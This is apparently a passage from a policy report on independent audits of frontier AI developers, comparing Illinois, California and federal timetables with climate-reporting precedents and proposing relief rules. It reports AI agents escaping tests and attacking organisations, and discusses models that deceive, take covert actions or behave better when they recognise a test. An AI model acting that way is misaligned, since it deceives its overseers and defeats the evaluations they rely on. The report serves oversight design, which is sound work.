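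| FRONTIER Act: large developers | Bill | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a firm qualifies, if later | Annual audit |
| FRONTIER Act: very large developers | Bill | One year after the first licensed verifier has capacity, or 90 days after a firm qualifies, if later | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The Illinois date is a deadline for hiring an auditor. Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains that the duty to publish a framework starts on the same day, so an auditor who reported in the first few months would have little to check. The public will probably see the first reports in late 2028 or 2029. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) notes that the later audit date gives the AI safety community roughly a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

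California's dates come partly from Executive Order N-9-26, which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as a response to public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. Mondaq (2026) reports that the order brought some deadlines forward by about a year, but gives two dates for the registry, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) supports the December date. If California keeps to this schedule, it will publish its criteria for verifiers eight months before Illinois developers need auditors. An Illinois developer could then treat a Californian designation as some evidence of an auditor's competence, although Illinois doesn't require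 one.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft. Under the draft, verifiers licensed by a Commerce Department centre would have audited large developers twice a year, and the centre's director could have asked for extra audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) gives the revenue threshold as $500 million. The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Most developers would be audited less often under the bill than under the draft. A frontier developer with annual revenue of $600 million would have had two audits a year under the draft, but under the bill it would have one, or none if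 it spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years.

### What the November elections changed

In September, Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is reworking the bill and may go ahead without him. The new version would override only state laws less strict than it, and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

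The change could preserve the Illinois audit requirement. If Congress passed the original text on 1 July 2027 and its ban on state audit rules took effect at once, the ban would cancel the Illinois requirement six months before it was due to begin. Federal audits would not start until July 2028. Under the reworked version, Illinois could presumably keep its audits unless the federal ones were at least as strict.

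Any bill still needs President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 or more of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed for an override. Trump wants faster AI development, but a veto isn't certain, because some of the industry now wants a federal rule. OpenAI endorsed the bill's audit requirement in September, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers would still be wise to plan for the Illinois date.

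California may move sooner than Congress. In November, a state report recommended that licensed verifiers carry out continuing assessments and send regulators unredacted findings. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) notes that the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Legislators return on 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

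### Three ways to start the clock

A fixed date, as in Illinois, lets everyone plan. An accounting firm can hire specialists in 2027 because it knows clients will need them in 2028. But the duty starts on that date even if nobody has agreed on a standard.

Legislators can instead start the duty when a condition is met, such as the adoption of a standard or the accreditation of enough auditors. The FRONTIER Act does this for its top tier, very large developers. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The duty would begin a year after the official first licensed a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the rules would be due by 28 December. If the first verifier with capacity got its licence on 1 July 2028, very large developers would need a verifier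 by 1 July 2029.

This condition has two weaknesses. The bill sets no deadline for the first licence, so an official who opposed the scheme could stop it by licensing nobody. And licensing one verifier would start the countdown for every developer in the tier, even if that verifier could take only one client. If the tier had five developers, four might have nobody to hire. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on the number of verifiers and their capacity, but its findings wouldn't affect the start date.

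A better condition would compare capacity with demand. For example, checks could begin once three independent verifiers can together handle all the covered developers. Waiting for a technical standard is riskier, because developers often help write these standards and some could delay their own audits by prolonging the drafting.

The third option is a fixed date that a regulator can postpone after a review. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used this power well in February 2004. It delayed the first Sarbanes-Oxley audits of internal controls by five months, from financial years ending in June to those ending in November, while the new audit oversight board finished its standard. The audits then went ahead. But the same power allowed the SEC to keep postponing the audits of small companies until Congress exempted them. A legislature could keep delays short and purposeful by allowing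 only one postponement, of at most a year and for published reasons, and by letting the duty start automatically if the regulator did nothing.

Lawmakers can set different triggers for different checks. A fixed date makes sense for checks that auditors can already do, such as comparing published scores with test logs. For checks that need more auditors or better methods, lawmakers could use a condition with a final date, such as a year after three verifiers are licensed or 1 January 2031, whichever comes first. The FRONTIER Act uses "whichever is later", so its top tier has no final date.

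### Starting early or waiting

Supporters of an early start argue that demand for checks leads people to develop methods for them, and Sarbanes-Oxley is a good precedent. Congress passed the act in July 2002, and by March 2004 the oversight board had written a detailed standard for auditing internal controls. Probably nobody would have written one if auditors had not been required to use it. But Congress had also created the board, given it power to set audit standards and funded it through fees on companies. The Illinois audit clause creates demand for audits but doesn't name anyone to write the standard. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Sarbanes-Oxley because it would require an official to set minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments within 180 days.

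Another argument for starting early is that audits find errors. In the first year of the Sarbanes-Oxley audits, several hundred companies disclosed serious weaknesses in their controls. Anthropic's corrections to its system cards show that AI developers also make errors that an auditor could catch without new methods. This is the best argument for starting soon, since it would hold even if the science of testing made no progress.

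Supporters also say the public needs reassurance now. Newsom's November announcement, published in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. An annual audit that reports in 2029 will do little to ease public alarm in 2026. Investigating each incident is much faster. METR, for example, published its findings on the July attack on Hugging Face in late August.

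Waiting also risks losing evidence permanently. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time. An auditor who starts in 2030 can't examine a test run from 2028 if the developer has deleted the logs. A duty to keep records should therefore start at once, whatever lawmakers decide about audits.

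Critics of an early start worry that auditors will sign statements that mean little. This is a real danger for conclusions about risk, but it doesn't justify delaying checks on whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the scores correctly.

Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies, because audit fees would be tiny next to their spending on AI. Specialists' time is scarcer than money, and an expert who spends a month confirming that a developer published its documents on time can't spend that month looking for dangerous abilities in a new model.

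Critics also fear that the first methods will remain in use even if they are poor. Experience with Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that a regulator can prevent this. Companies complained that the first audit standard was expensive and too detailed, and in 2007 the board replaced it with a more flexible one. Changing a method that legislators have written into a statute would be harder.

Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed AI verifiers, praises the FRONTIER Act for not writing a single test method into law. The government would license competing verifiers, which could improve their methods as the science advanced. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also thinks this would keep the rules flexible.

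Competition wouldn't necessarily favour the best methods, because a developer might prefer a verifier that finds fewer problems. The bill tries to counter this by requiring the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, but those flaws may become clear only after something has gone wrong. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct, so their main risk would be losing the licence.

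Readers would also find it hard to compare two developers whose auditors used different methods. This matters more for compute, where the state could write one set of counting rules for every auditor to follow. Nobody knows yet which tests for dangerous abilities are best, so some inconsistency there is probably worth accepting while auditors try several.

### How often to check

Annual audits are better suited to things that change slowly, such as who has the power to stop a release or how a company stores its logs, than to models, which can change several times a year. Anthropic, for example, published system cards for at least three sets of new models in 2026. If an Illinois audit covers a calendar year, a model released in February 2028 might get its first published findings in spring 2029, when its developer may already have replaced it.

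Some auditors already offer quarterly checks. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint service from the accountancy body AICPA and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical testing of its agents, repeated every quarter. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain if this market grows. Repeating a fixed set of security tests every three months is also easier than working out how much a new model could help someone build a weapon.

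Quarterly checks are most useful for models that a developer uses only internally. These models never trigger a release check, yet they may be more capable than anything the developer sells. In Illinois, an auditor could compare a few of a developer's quarterly summaries of internal risks with its records.

Checks triggered by a release bring scrutiny when the public is about to depend on a new model. But if the developer can't release the model until the auditor has finished, everyone involved will be under pressure to hurry. That pressure would ease if auditors checked compute figures and test records after release, for example within 60 days. Tests for the most dangerous abilities should still come before release, because a finding two months later might be too late. The developer may also call a new model a minor update to avoid the check. The FRONTIER Act would help with this by requiring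 regulations that define a substantial modification.

California's proposal for independent testing at every stage would take far more work than annual audits. If ten developers each released three models a year and an outside group tested every model at three stages, the group would run 90 rounds of testing a year, compared with ten audits. The state would have to limit the number of models tested or the depth of the tests.

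The bill's rules for very large developers sensibly combine regular checks with checks triggered by events. The verifier decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It must also report within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained new abilities. The developer then has seven days to describe its response, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that response is adequate. The government can order an extra assessment after a serious incident or to see whether someone else gets the same result. All this depends on the verifier having enough access between reports to notice that something has changed.

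### Voluntary assurance as a first stage

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
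- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor, set the methods auditors must use, or require companies to publish the results. Desai points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, have that firm look at a small part of them, and keep the report private.

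The board committee is a useful addition because an auditor's warning is more likely to have an effect if it reaches people who can overrule the managers responsible for a release. The accord also suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. That would make the accord a first stage, but it gives no test for deciding when voluntary checks have worked well enough or badly enough to justify a law.

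In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific promise to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors partly fulfill his pledge, with less access than he promised. If Apollo Research's team started as soon as OpenAI signed, its four months would end in mid-March 2027. In early December the public could read about the terms of the agreements but not yet about any findings.

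Apollo's work could help Illinois because its reports should show how long a team needs to understand a developer's systems and which requests the developer refuses. An accounting firm preparing for 2028 would learn more from that than from another set of principles. Legislators could ask companies in voluntary schemes to publish the hours worked, the methods used and the access refused, so that later auditors have earlier work to draw on.

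Voluntary assurance can't replace a mandate, because developers choose which risks outsiders examine and can let the contract end, and those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. But voluntary assurance can run while legislators and regulators prepare the mandatory stage, provided that stage already has a start date. Otherwise companies can cite the voluntary scheme as a reason to delay the law.

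### Staged assurance in climate and sustainability reporting

Climate and sustainability rules are the closest precedent for raising the level of assurance in steps. Three of them included plans to move from limited to reasonable assurance.

| Rule | Planned first disclosure | Planned limited assurance | Planned reasonable assurance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC climate rule (2024), largest listed companies | Emissions for the 2026 financial year | 2029 financial year | 2033 financial year | The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 and stopped defending it in court in March 2025 |
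| California SB 253 (2023), companies with revenue above $1 billion | Reports due in 2026 | 2026 | 2030 | First deadline set for 10 August 2026, with no assurance required in the first year |
| EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), first wave | 2024 financial year | Same year | After a feasibility review, with a standard due by October 2028 | Limited assurance began in 2025; the EU dropped the move to reasonable assurance in 2026 |

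None of the three had reached reasonable assurance by late 2026, and only SB 253 still had a date for it. Politics partly explains what happened at the SEC, since opponents sued as soon as it adopted the rule and later commissioners abandoned it. But the SEC had also set a very long timetable. Its 2022 proposal would have required reasonable assurance three years after the largest companies first disclosed their emissions, and the final rule extended that to seven years. A requirement that far off has to survive at least one presidential election, and companies have little reason to prepare for it.

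The EU's experience shows that limited assurance can begin before every part of the system is ready. Auditors checked the first CSRD reports in 2025 without a common EU assurance standard. That standard was due in October 2026, but the EU has since postponed it to July 2027. Auditors could work without it because they had general assurance standards such as ISAE 3000, and because the EU had already adopted detailed rules on what companies had to report. AI auditors have the general standards too, but mostly lack the reporting rules. An AI law therefore needs rules for counting compute more urgently than a special standard for AI auditors.

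SB 253 also requires stricter checks sooner for figures that are easier to measure. A company's own emissions, and those from the electricity it buys, are due to be checked to the level of reasonable assurance from 2030. Limited assurance is due to begin that same year for emissions from its suppliers and customers, which a company usually has to estimate from other people's data. Checks on compute figures and safety tests could be phased in the same way, although it isn't yet clear that California will keep to its schedule.

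### A five-year timetable

Suppose a state passes a law in 2027 and adopts rules for counting compute by the end of that year. The law covers two of the invented companies from earlier, Firm A and Firm B. Firm A has revenue of $30 billion. Firm B has revenue of only $90 million but a research budget of $1.2 billion, so the law covers it through a spending test.

| Year | Firm A: compute | Firm A: safety tests | Firm B: compute | Firm B: safety tests |
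|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures | Agreed-upon procedures | Publish results and keep logs |
| 2029 | Limited assurance | Limited assurance that tests ran as described | Limited assurance | Agreed-upon procedures |
| 2030 | Reasonable assurance | As in 2029, plus reruns of some tests | Limited assurance | Limited assurance that tests ran as described |
| 2031 | Reasonable assurance | As in 2030; the state reviews the next step | Reasonable assurance | As in 2030 |
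| 2032 | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable assurance that tests ran as described, plus reruns | Reasonable assurance | As in 2031, plus reruns of some tests |

In 2028 Firm A's auditor can compare the compute figure with job logs, invoices and the chip inventory. Reasonable assurance should wait, because it requires the auditor to test the firm's controls over its logs. The firm should first have a year or two to run those controls and fix the faults. For safety tests, the state can list simple checks, such as rescoring a sample of answers, without deciding what makes a good test. Firm B has fewer staff to deal with auditors, so it starts with a short list of checks on compute. It must keep its test logs from the first day because its auditor will need them later.

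In 2029 Firm A's auditor takes on more responsibility for the safety tests, which is easier after a year of working with the same records. Firm B makes the same change a year later and can use checklists that Firm A's auditor has already tried.

Firm A's compute figure reaches reasonable assurance in 2030. Compute goes first mainly because the job logs that record training also record test runs. Once an auditor has established that nobody can quietly delete or rename a job, the auditor can search the same logs for tests that the firm ran but didn't publish, which makes the later conclusions about safety tests more reliable. The accuracy of the compute figure itself matters less, because both firms are so far above 10^26 operations that a modest error wouldn't change their duties.

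An outside group also starts rerunning some of Firm A's tests in 2030. The auditor reports how far the group's scores differ from Firm A's but gives no overall conclusion, because results can vary for innocent reasons. Starting with one large developer lets testers agree on how much variation to expect before they rerun Firm B's tests in 2032.

In 2031 Firm B's compute figure reaches reasonable assurance, and the state reviews whether auditors are ready for the next step on Firm A's tests. It can postpone that step once, by up to a year, if it publishes evidence that there are too few qualified auditors. If it does nothing, the step takes effect in 2032. From then on, Firm A's auditor must have enough evidence to state that the firm ran its tests as described and left none out of its published list. The auditor still does not judge whether the results show that a model is safe.

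Throughout the five years, auditors would check the compute figure and test records for each new model within 60 days of its release, and the firms' controls once a year. Firm B's safety tests would remain at limited assurance in 2032 because a higher level of assurance would take specialists away from companies whose models have far more users. If Firm B's revenue passed $500 million, it would move to Firm A's schedule the following year. Firm B would have had an auditor since 2028, so it would still have independent checks if a legislature later cancelled some of the increases.

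## What relief could look like for figures that are hard to measure

Training runs and safety tests leave records that an auditor can compare with what a developer published. Some figures are harder to check, because nobody agrees on what to count or because the count doesn't measure what readers care about. Lawmakers can demand these figures anyway, leave them out, or grant relief. If they grant relief, they have to decide which figures qualify and what the developer must supply instead.

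### Four hard categories

Developers run many small experiments, including some that fail, before they train a large model. Job logs record all of these, so a developer can add up the total fairly easily, but assigning it to a model is harder. Suppose Firm A, the invented company with revenue of $30 billion, uses 10^26 operations on 400 experiments and applies what it learns to three models. It could add the whole amount to each model's total, add a third to each, or add nothing on the grounds that the experiments taught its staff and not the models. The choice could change one model's figure by 10^26 operations, which equals the Illinois threshold.

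When a supplier does the computing, the records exist but belong to the supplier. A company that sells training data may use large models to write it, then sell the same data to four developers. If each developer counts all the computing behind the data, the same operations are counted four times. If each counts a quarter, its figure changes whenever the supplier finds another customer. Shared clusters cause a similar problem. The operator can tell which customer ran which job, but has no obvious way to divide among customers the hours when chips sat idle in reserve.

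Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers publish how they divide their computing, so that outsiders could verify a deliberate slowdown in AI research. One of the loopholes that worry them most is that a developer could move research to another company's chips and leave it out of the disclosure without lying outright.

California may soon ask developers for a third figure that is hard to measure, the compute they use to automate AI research. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the state's November 2026 recommendations would have developers report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could then cap that share. The Governor's office presents the cap as a way to limit recursive self-improvement.

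To produce this figure, a developer has to decide what counts as AI research. Dean and Larsen would have it log every job, then use AI classifiers and human reviewers to separate research that makes models more capable from everything else. They admit they have no precise definition of such research. An experiment on getting a model to follow instructions, for example, may make it both safer and more useful. They would count any work that improves capabilities at all. They would also list separately any computing that serves customers but produces text the developer later trains on. In their example of a company's disclosure, this category is 2% of all computing and capabilities research is 64%.

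The developer must also decide when AI is doing the research. Suppose an AI agent uses 200 chip-hours to design an experiment, then launches it, and the experiment uses another 50,000. The compute used to automate research could be counted as 200 chip-hours or 50,200. Dean and Larsen's log would link each agent to the jobs it started, so a developer could calculate either number, but a law would have to specify which one to report.

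Tests for deception or loss of control are the fourth category. A model that deceives people might also behave well when it recognises a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they found that o3 took fewer covert actions when it believed it was being tested, so they could not rule out that this explained part of the fall. California's June 2025 expert report, quoted in TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, warned that such behaviour could present "significant challenges to measuring loss of control risks".

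Rare behaviour is hard to measure even if the model doesn't recognise the test. If a model deceives nobody in 1,000 runs, its true rate of deception could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, a model that does a million tasks a day would deceive someone about 3,000 times.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic has voluntarily published a figure close to the one California wants. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it introduced its R&D Automation Index. By this measure, its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

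A model that rates work by another version of itself may give it too much credit. Suppose the raters wrongly credited Claude with one in ten of the tasks people had led, and missed one in ten of the tasks it had led. A true share of 20% would then appear as 26%. But the same error would have produced a figure of about 10% in February, when Anthropic reported less than 1%, so a constant error can't explain much of the rise. The error may have grown, however, because the work in August probably included more borderline cases.

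An auditor could check this by having people rate a random sample of tasks without seeing the models' ratings. With 400 tasks, the sampling error on a share of 26% would be about four percentage points either way. The raters would still need a clear definition of "led". The index also measures work, not computing, so even a perfect version would not provide the figure California wants.

### Changing when or how a developer reports

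A later start gives developers time to build records and agree on definitions, but readers lose the first years of data, which they need as a baseline for judging later figures. This is a large loss when the quantity changes as quickly as Anthropic's index did. Wiblin thinks AI systems might be able to do essentially all the work of building their successors by summer 2027. He points out that a California law passed that year would normally take effect only in January 2028. His forecast may be too early, but a further delay of two years would be hard to defend. Developers can also use the extra time to lobby for another delay instead of preparing.

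If a developer reports a range instead of a single number, readers can't reliably rank it against its competitors or spot a small change. The developer can also make the range so wide that it almost certainly contains the true figure. A regulator could discourage wide ranges by applying any limit to the upper end, so that a developer reporting 20–45% would count as using 45%. The developer would then gain by measuring more precisely, but also by setting the upper end too low, so an auditor should check how it chose both ends.

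A method statement explains how the developer counts but doesn't give the result. Readers can compare two developers' definitions and see what each leaves out, but they don't learn whether the amount is large or small. A developer could also describe a careful method that it seldom uses. This kind of relief works much better alongside a range than in place of one.

A qualitative account has the same gap and is easier to abuse. "AI agents carry out a growing part of our research under staff supervision" could describe a company where agents do 5% of the work or 50%, and the developer could publish the same sentence every quarter. Lawmakers could make the account more useful by asking for facts, such as the largest project that agents ran and which decisions still needed a person's approval.

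A "comply or explain" rule would let a developer omit a figure if it gave a reason. British listed companies have followed their corporate governance code on this basis since the 1990s. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, studied 245 companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance rose, but that companies that didn't comply often gave standard explanations. Shareholders can vote against directors who explain themselves badly, but most people exposed to an AI developer's risks can't. A regulator would need the power to reject an explanation, or developers could all omit the figure and cite the same difficulty.

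### Changing who sees the figure or checks it

Developers already file some information confidentially. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the public can't use a records request to obtain large developers' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Illinois has a similar rule and limits access to officials who need the information. The public has to trust those officials to understand a summary and act on it. A developer may also ask for secrecy because a result is embarrassing.

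Developers have a good reason to keep some deception tests confidential, however. If a developer publishes its test scenarios, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them. The developer could publish the number of runs and the results, and give the scenarios only to the regulator and the auditor.

Lawmakers can also leave a figure outside the auditor's scope. Readers still see the number but have no independent evidence that it is right, and they may not realise this if it appears next to audited figures. A developer could exploit the exclusion by moving awkward work into the unaudited category, for example by relabelling capabilities research as safety research. Lawmakers should at least require the word "unaudited" beside the number. Having the auditor check the records behind it without giving a conclusion would be better.

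Dean and Larsen suggest disclosing a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the developer has classified as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute each used. Outsiders could then look for relabelled work. With a sample this small, up to about 10% of the compute in that category could still belong elsewhere even if every sampled project was classified correctly. Dean and Larsen think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if developers had strong reasons to cheat, but they argue their basic method wouldn't be robust enough to verify a slowdown.

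### Good-faith estimates and the Illinois penalties

The remaining form of relief protects developers from penalties for honest mistakes. The Illinois General Assembly's text bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks, but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

A developer must meet both conditions, good faith and reasonableness. Suppose Firm A announces that its new model "shows no tendency to escape human control". If its researchers had told managers that the model recognised most of the tests as tests, the managers would struggle to show good faith. If nobody knew this because Firm A had run the tests only once, the managers might be honest, but the statement would probably not be reasonable. If Firm A had run thousands of varied tests, looked for signs that the model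 recognised them and published what it found, the exception should protect it even if the model later escaped.

Without such an exception, a cautious lawyer would tell Firm A to publish as little as possible about anything uncertain. The exception also weakens readers' protection against statements that turn out to be wrong, however, and a developer may benefit from knowing less. A company that never checks whether its model recognises tests can sincerely report that it has no evidence that the model does. The reasonableness condition could prevent this, but only if a court or regulator establishes what a reasonable developer would have checked.

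The fine depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation. Firm A earns that much in about 18 minutes, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it. Bad publicity or an investor's lawsuit under other laws may deter it more. The Illinois law does not itself give people harmed by a false statement a right to sue.

The good-faith exception doesn't cover a large developer's annual registration. A developer that includes false information in it can face a penalty of $1,000 a day until it corrects the information. If the emergency management agency used the registration form to collect estimates of the compute behind automated research, a developer could face this penalty for an honest error. The agency could avoid the problem by asking for a range and a description of the method, both of which a developer can state truthfully.

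California's good-faith exception came from a compromise. Legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opposition and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. An analysis from the California Assembly (2025) lists other changes, including the good-faith exception, a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and confidential filing for internal-use risks. There is a reasonable argument for each change, but together they mean that a California developer can misjudge an internal risk, report it only to the state, face no independent audit, and pay no penalty if the mistake was honest and reasonable.

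Climate law offers a narrower kind of protection. California's SB 253 protects companies from penalties for errors in their estimates of suppliers' and customers' emissions if they made the estimates in good faith and on a reasonable basis. From 2027 to 2030, the state can penalise a company over these estimates only for failing to file them. For three years, Australia protects companies from most private lawsuits over similar estimates, but its securities regulator can still act. In both cases, part of the protection ends on a date companies know in advance.

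### What happened with Scope 3 emissions

Scope 3 emissions are those of a company's suppliers and customers. For a carmaker, they include emissions from making the steel it buys and from driving the cars it sells. The carmaker is reporting on activity that it doesn't control and can't measure directly, as an AI developer does when it reports compute used by its suppliers.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) issued its climate standard, IFRS S2, in 2023. Countries decide whether to make companies follow it. The standard includes several forms of relief for Scope 3 emissions. A company can omit them in the first year it applies the standard. After that, it must estimate them using reasonable information it can get without "undue cost or effort". What counts as undue depends on the company's circumstances and on how useful the information would be to investors.

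The test of undue cost limits how hard a company must look for data, but doesn't normally excuse it from giving a figure. If a carmaker can't get emissions data from a steel supplier, it can multiply the tonnes of steel it bought by the industry's average emissions per tonne. It must also disclose how much of its estimate uses data from its own suppliers and customers, and how much uses verified data. A company may omit the figure only in the rare case where it can't estimate it after every reasonable effort, and it must then explain how it manages those emissions.

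This works better than a plain exemption because readers get a number and some indication of its quality. But if the carmaker replaces the industry average with data from a supplier that pollutes more than average, its reported emissions rise even though nobody has polluted more. Better records of automated research could raise a developer's reported figure in the same way, so the developer should recalculate the previous year's figure by the new method.

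In December 2025 the ISSB amended the standard, with effect from 2027. Banks and insurers may now leave out emissions linked to derivatives, to share and bond issues they arrange for clients, and to the activities they insure. The original text was unclear about whether it covered some of these. Methods for derivatives were lacking, but an industry partnership had already published methods for insurance and for share and bond issues. The ISSB set no end date for the exclusion, so companies won't automatically have to report these emissions once better methods exist.

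Reporting has improved, but there is little evidence that IFRS S2 caused it. *Scope 3 Emissions* (Nguyen, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues, 2023) found that companies were covering more categories over time but that their reports were generally still incomplete. Its data predate the standard. In 2024 the index provider FTSE Russell reported that 45% of about 4,000 large and medium-sized listed companies disclosed Scope 3 emissions, and that more than half of these disclosures left out the categories that mattered most. Companies tend to begin with what is easy to count, such as business travel, and an AI developer would probably do the same.

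It is too early to judge the standard's own relief, since few companies had to apply the standard before 2025. Some governments have already extended the delay. In 2025 Singapore kept 2026 as the start of Scope 3 reporting for companies in its main share index but made it voluntary for other listed companies until further notice.

### A model relief clause

A clause for AI developers could borrow the duty to estimate from IFRS S2 and add an end date:

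1. **Eligibility.** A developer may claim relief for a figure only if the regulator has listed its category and either no accepted method exists or reasonable methods give results that differ by a factor of 1.5 or more.
2. **Substitute disclosure.** The developer must publish a range or count, its method, and any other facts the regulator specifies for that category. It must give the regulator the supporting details confidentially.
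3. **Checks.** An auditor must perform the checks that the regulator lists and publish the findings, without giving an overall conclusion.
4. **Honest errors.** The developer pays no penalty for an error if it followed its published method in good faith, kept its records, and corrected the error within 30 days of discovering it.
5. **Expiry.** Relief ends two years after the regulator lists the category. The regulator may extend it once, by one year, if it publishes its reasons.
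6. **After expiry.** If there is still no accepted method, the developer must assume the result within its range of uncertainty that implies the greatest risk.

A developer with relief under this clause must still report incidents, keep its logs and carry out the tests in its safety framework. If the developer already calculates the figure to decide whether to release a model, the regulator should also require it to publish that calculation. Otherwise the developer could tell the public that the figure is impossible to estimate while its managers rely on it.

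Suppose that on 1 January 2028 a state lists both compute for automating AI research and tests for deception. Firm A uses 100 million chip-hours in the first quarter. Agents use 6 million of these and launch experiments that use another 18 million. Staff launch agent-designed experiments that use 22 million more. Automated research takes 24% of Firm A's compute on a narrow definition, and 46% if the experiments launched by staff also count. The higher result is about 1.9 times the lower one, so the category qualifies.

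Firm A also runs 2,000 deception tests. The model deceives the testers in six, a rate of 0.3%. In 700 runs the model writes in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and it deceives the testers in one of those. In the other 1,300 it deceives them five times, a rate of almost 0.4%. The numbers are too small to show that recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, and the model may have recognised other tests without mentioning it. No accepted method turns these counts into a rate for ordinary use, so this category qualifies too.

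| | Compute for automating AI research | Deception tests |
|---|---|---|
| What Firm A publishes | 24–46%, with the three amounts behind the range | Runs, deceptions and signs that the model recognised a test, plus what counted as each |
| What it files confidentially | The job list and project descriptions | The scenarios and full transcripts |
| What the auditor does | Compares the totals with job logs and reviews a random sample of projects | Confirms that the list of runs is complete and rescores a sample |
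| What readers still don't know | How much of the agent-designed research people really directed | How often the model would deceive people in ordinary use |
| What happens in 2030 without an extension or an accepted method | The state uses 46% for any cap | Firm A must choose safeguards that would work if the model were deceptive |

The last step is the harshest part of the clause. If the state had capped automated research at 40% of compute, Firm A would be over the limit in 2030 because of a disagreement about definitions. It would have had two years to help settle that disagreement, and it could cut its agents' work to stay under the cap. The clause would also stop Firm A from citing a low deception score as a reason to remove monitoring. Firm A could still release the model if other safeguards, such as limits on what the model can do without approval, made the risk acceptable.

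The rule for deception would be hard to set because a sufficiently deceptive model might defeat almost any safeguard. The regulator would have to specify what kind of deception the developer must guard against. It might start with behaviour already seen in tests or incidents, and add more capable forms as models improve.

### When the riskiest matters are the hardest to measure

The most serious objection to relief is that it may apply where the public most needs scrutiny. Developers don't need relief to count chips or publish a model's release date. The two categories in the example are hard to measure and bear directly on whether people keep control of AI. A developer could follow every rule for the easy figures and use relief to avoid useful disclosure in both categories.

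The objection is convincing against permanent exemptions and exclusions from the auditor's scope. Something similar has already happened with SB 53, when legislators responded to opposition by softening the rules on internal use, where automated research takes place. Wiblin notes that when Governor-elect Becerra welcomed the November report, he named standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap on recursive self-improvement. Politicians may find the cap easiest to drop, though it is also the hardest part to measure.

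However, refusing all relief would not solve the problem. If the state demanded a single figure for automated research, Firm A could report 24% and defend it, and readers would not know that a different definition would almost double it. An auditor forced to give a conclusion on deception would be in a worse position, and the public might trust a dangerous model because it had passed. Readers would learn more from a range with its components than from a single figure or a forced conclusion.

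Lawmakers can also learn about hard-to-measure risks by asking for things that are easier to count. Nobody can yet measure a model's tendency to escape control, but a developer can count the times a model has escaped. Illinois requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. They must report a model that deceives them only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke deception and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to Wiblin, California's report would require developers to disclose any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. This would give regulators evidence from ordinary use, which deception tests can't supply.

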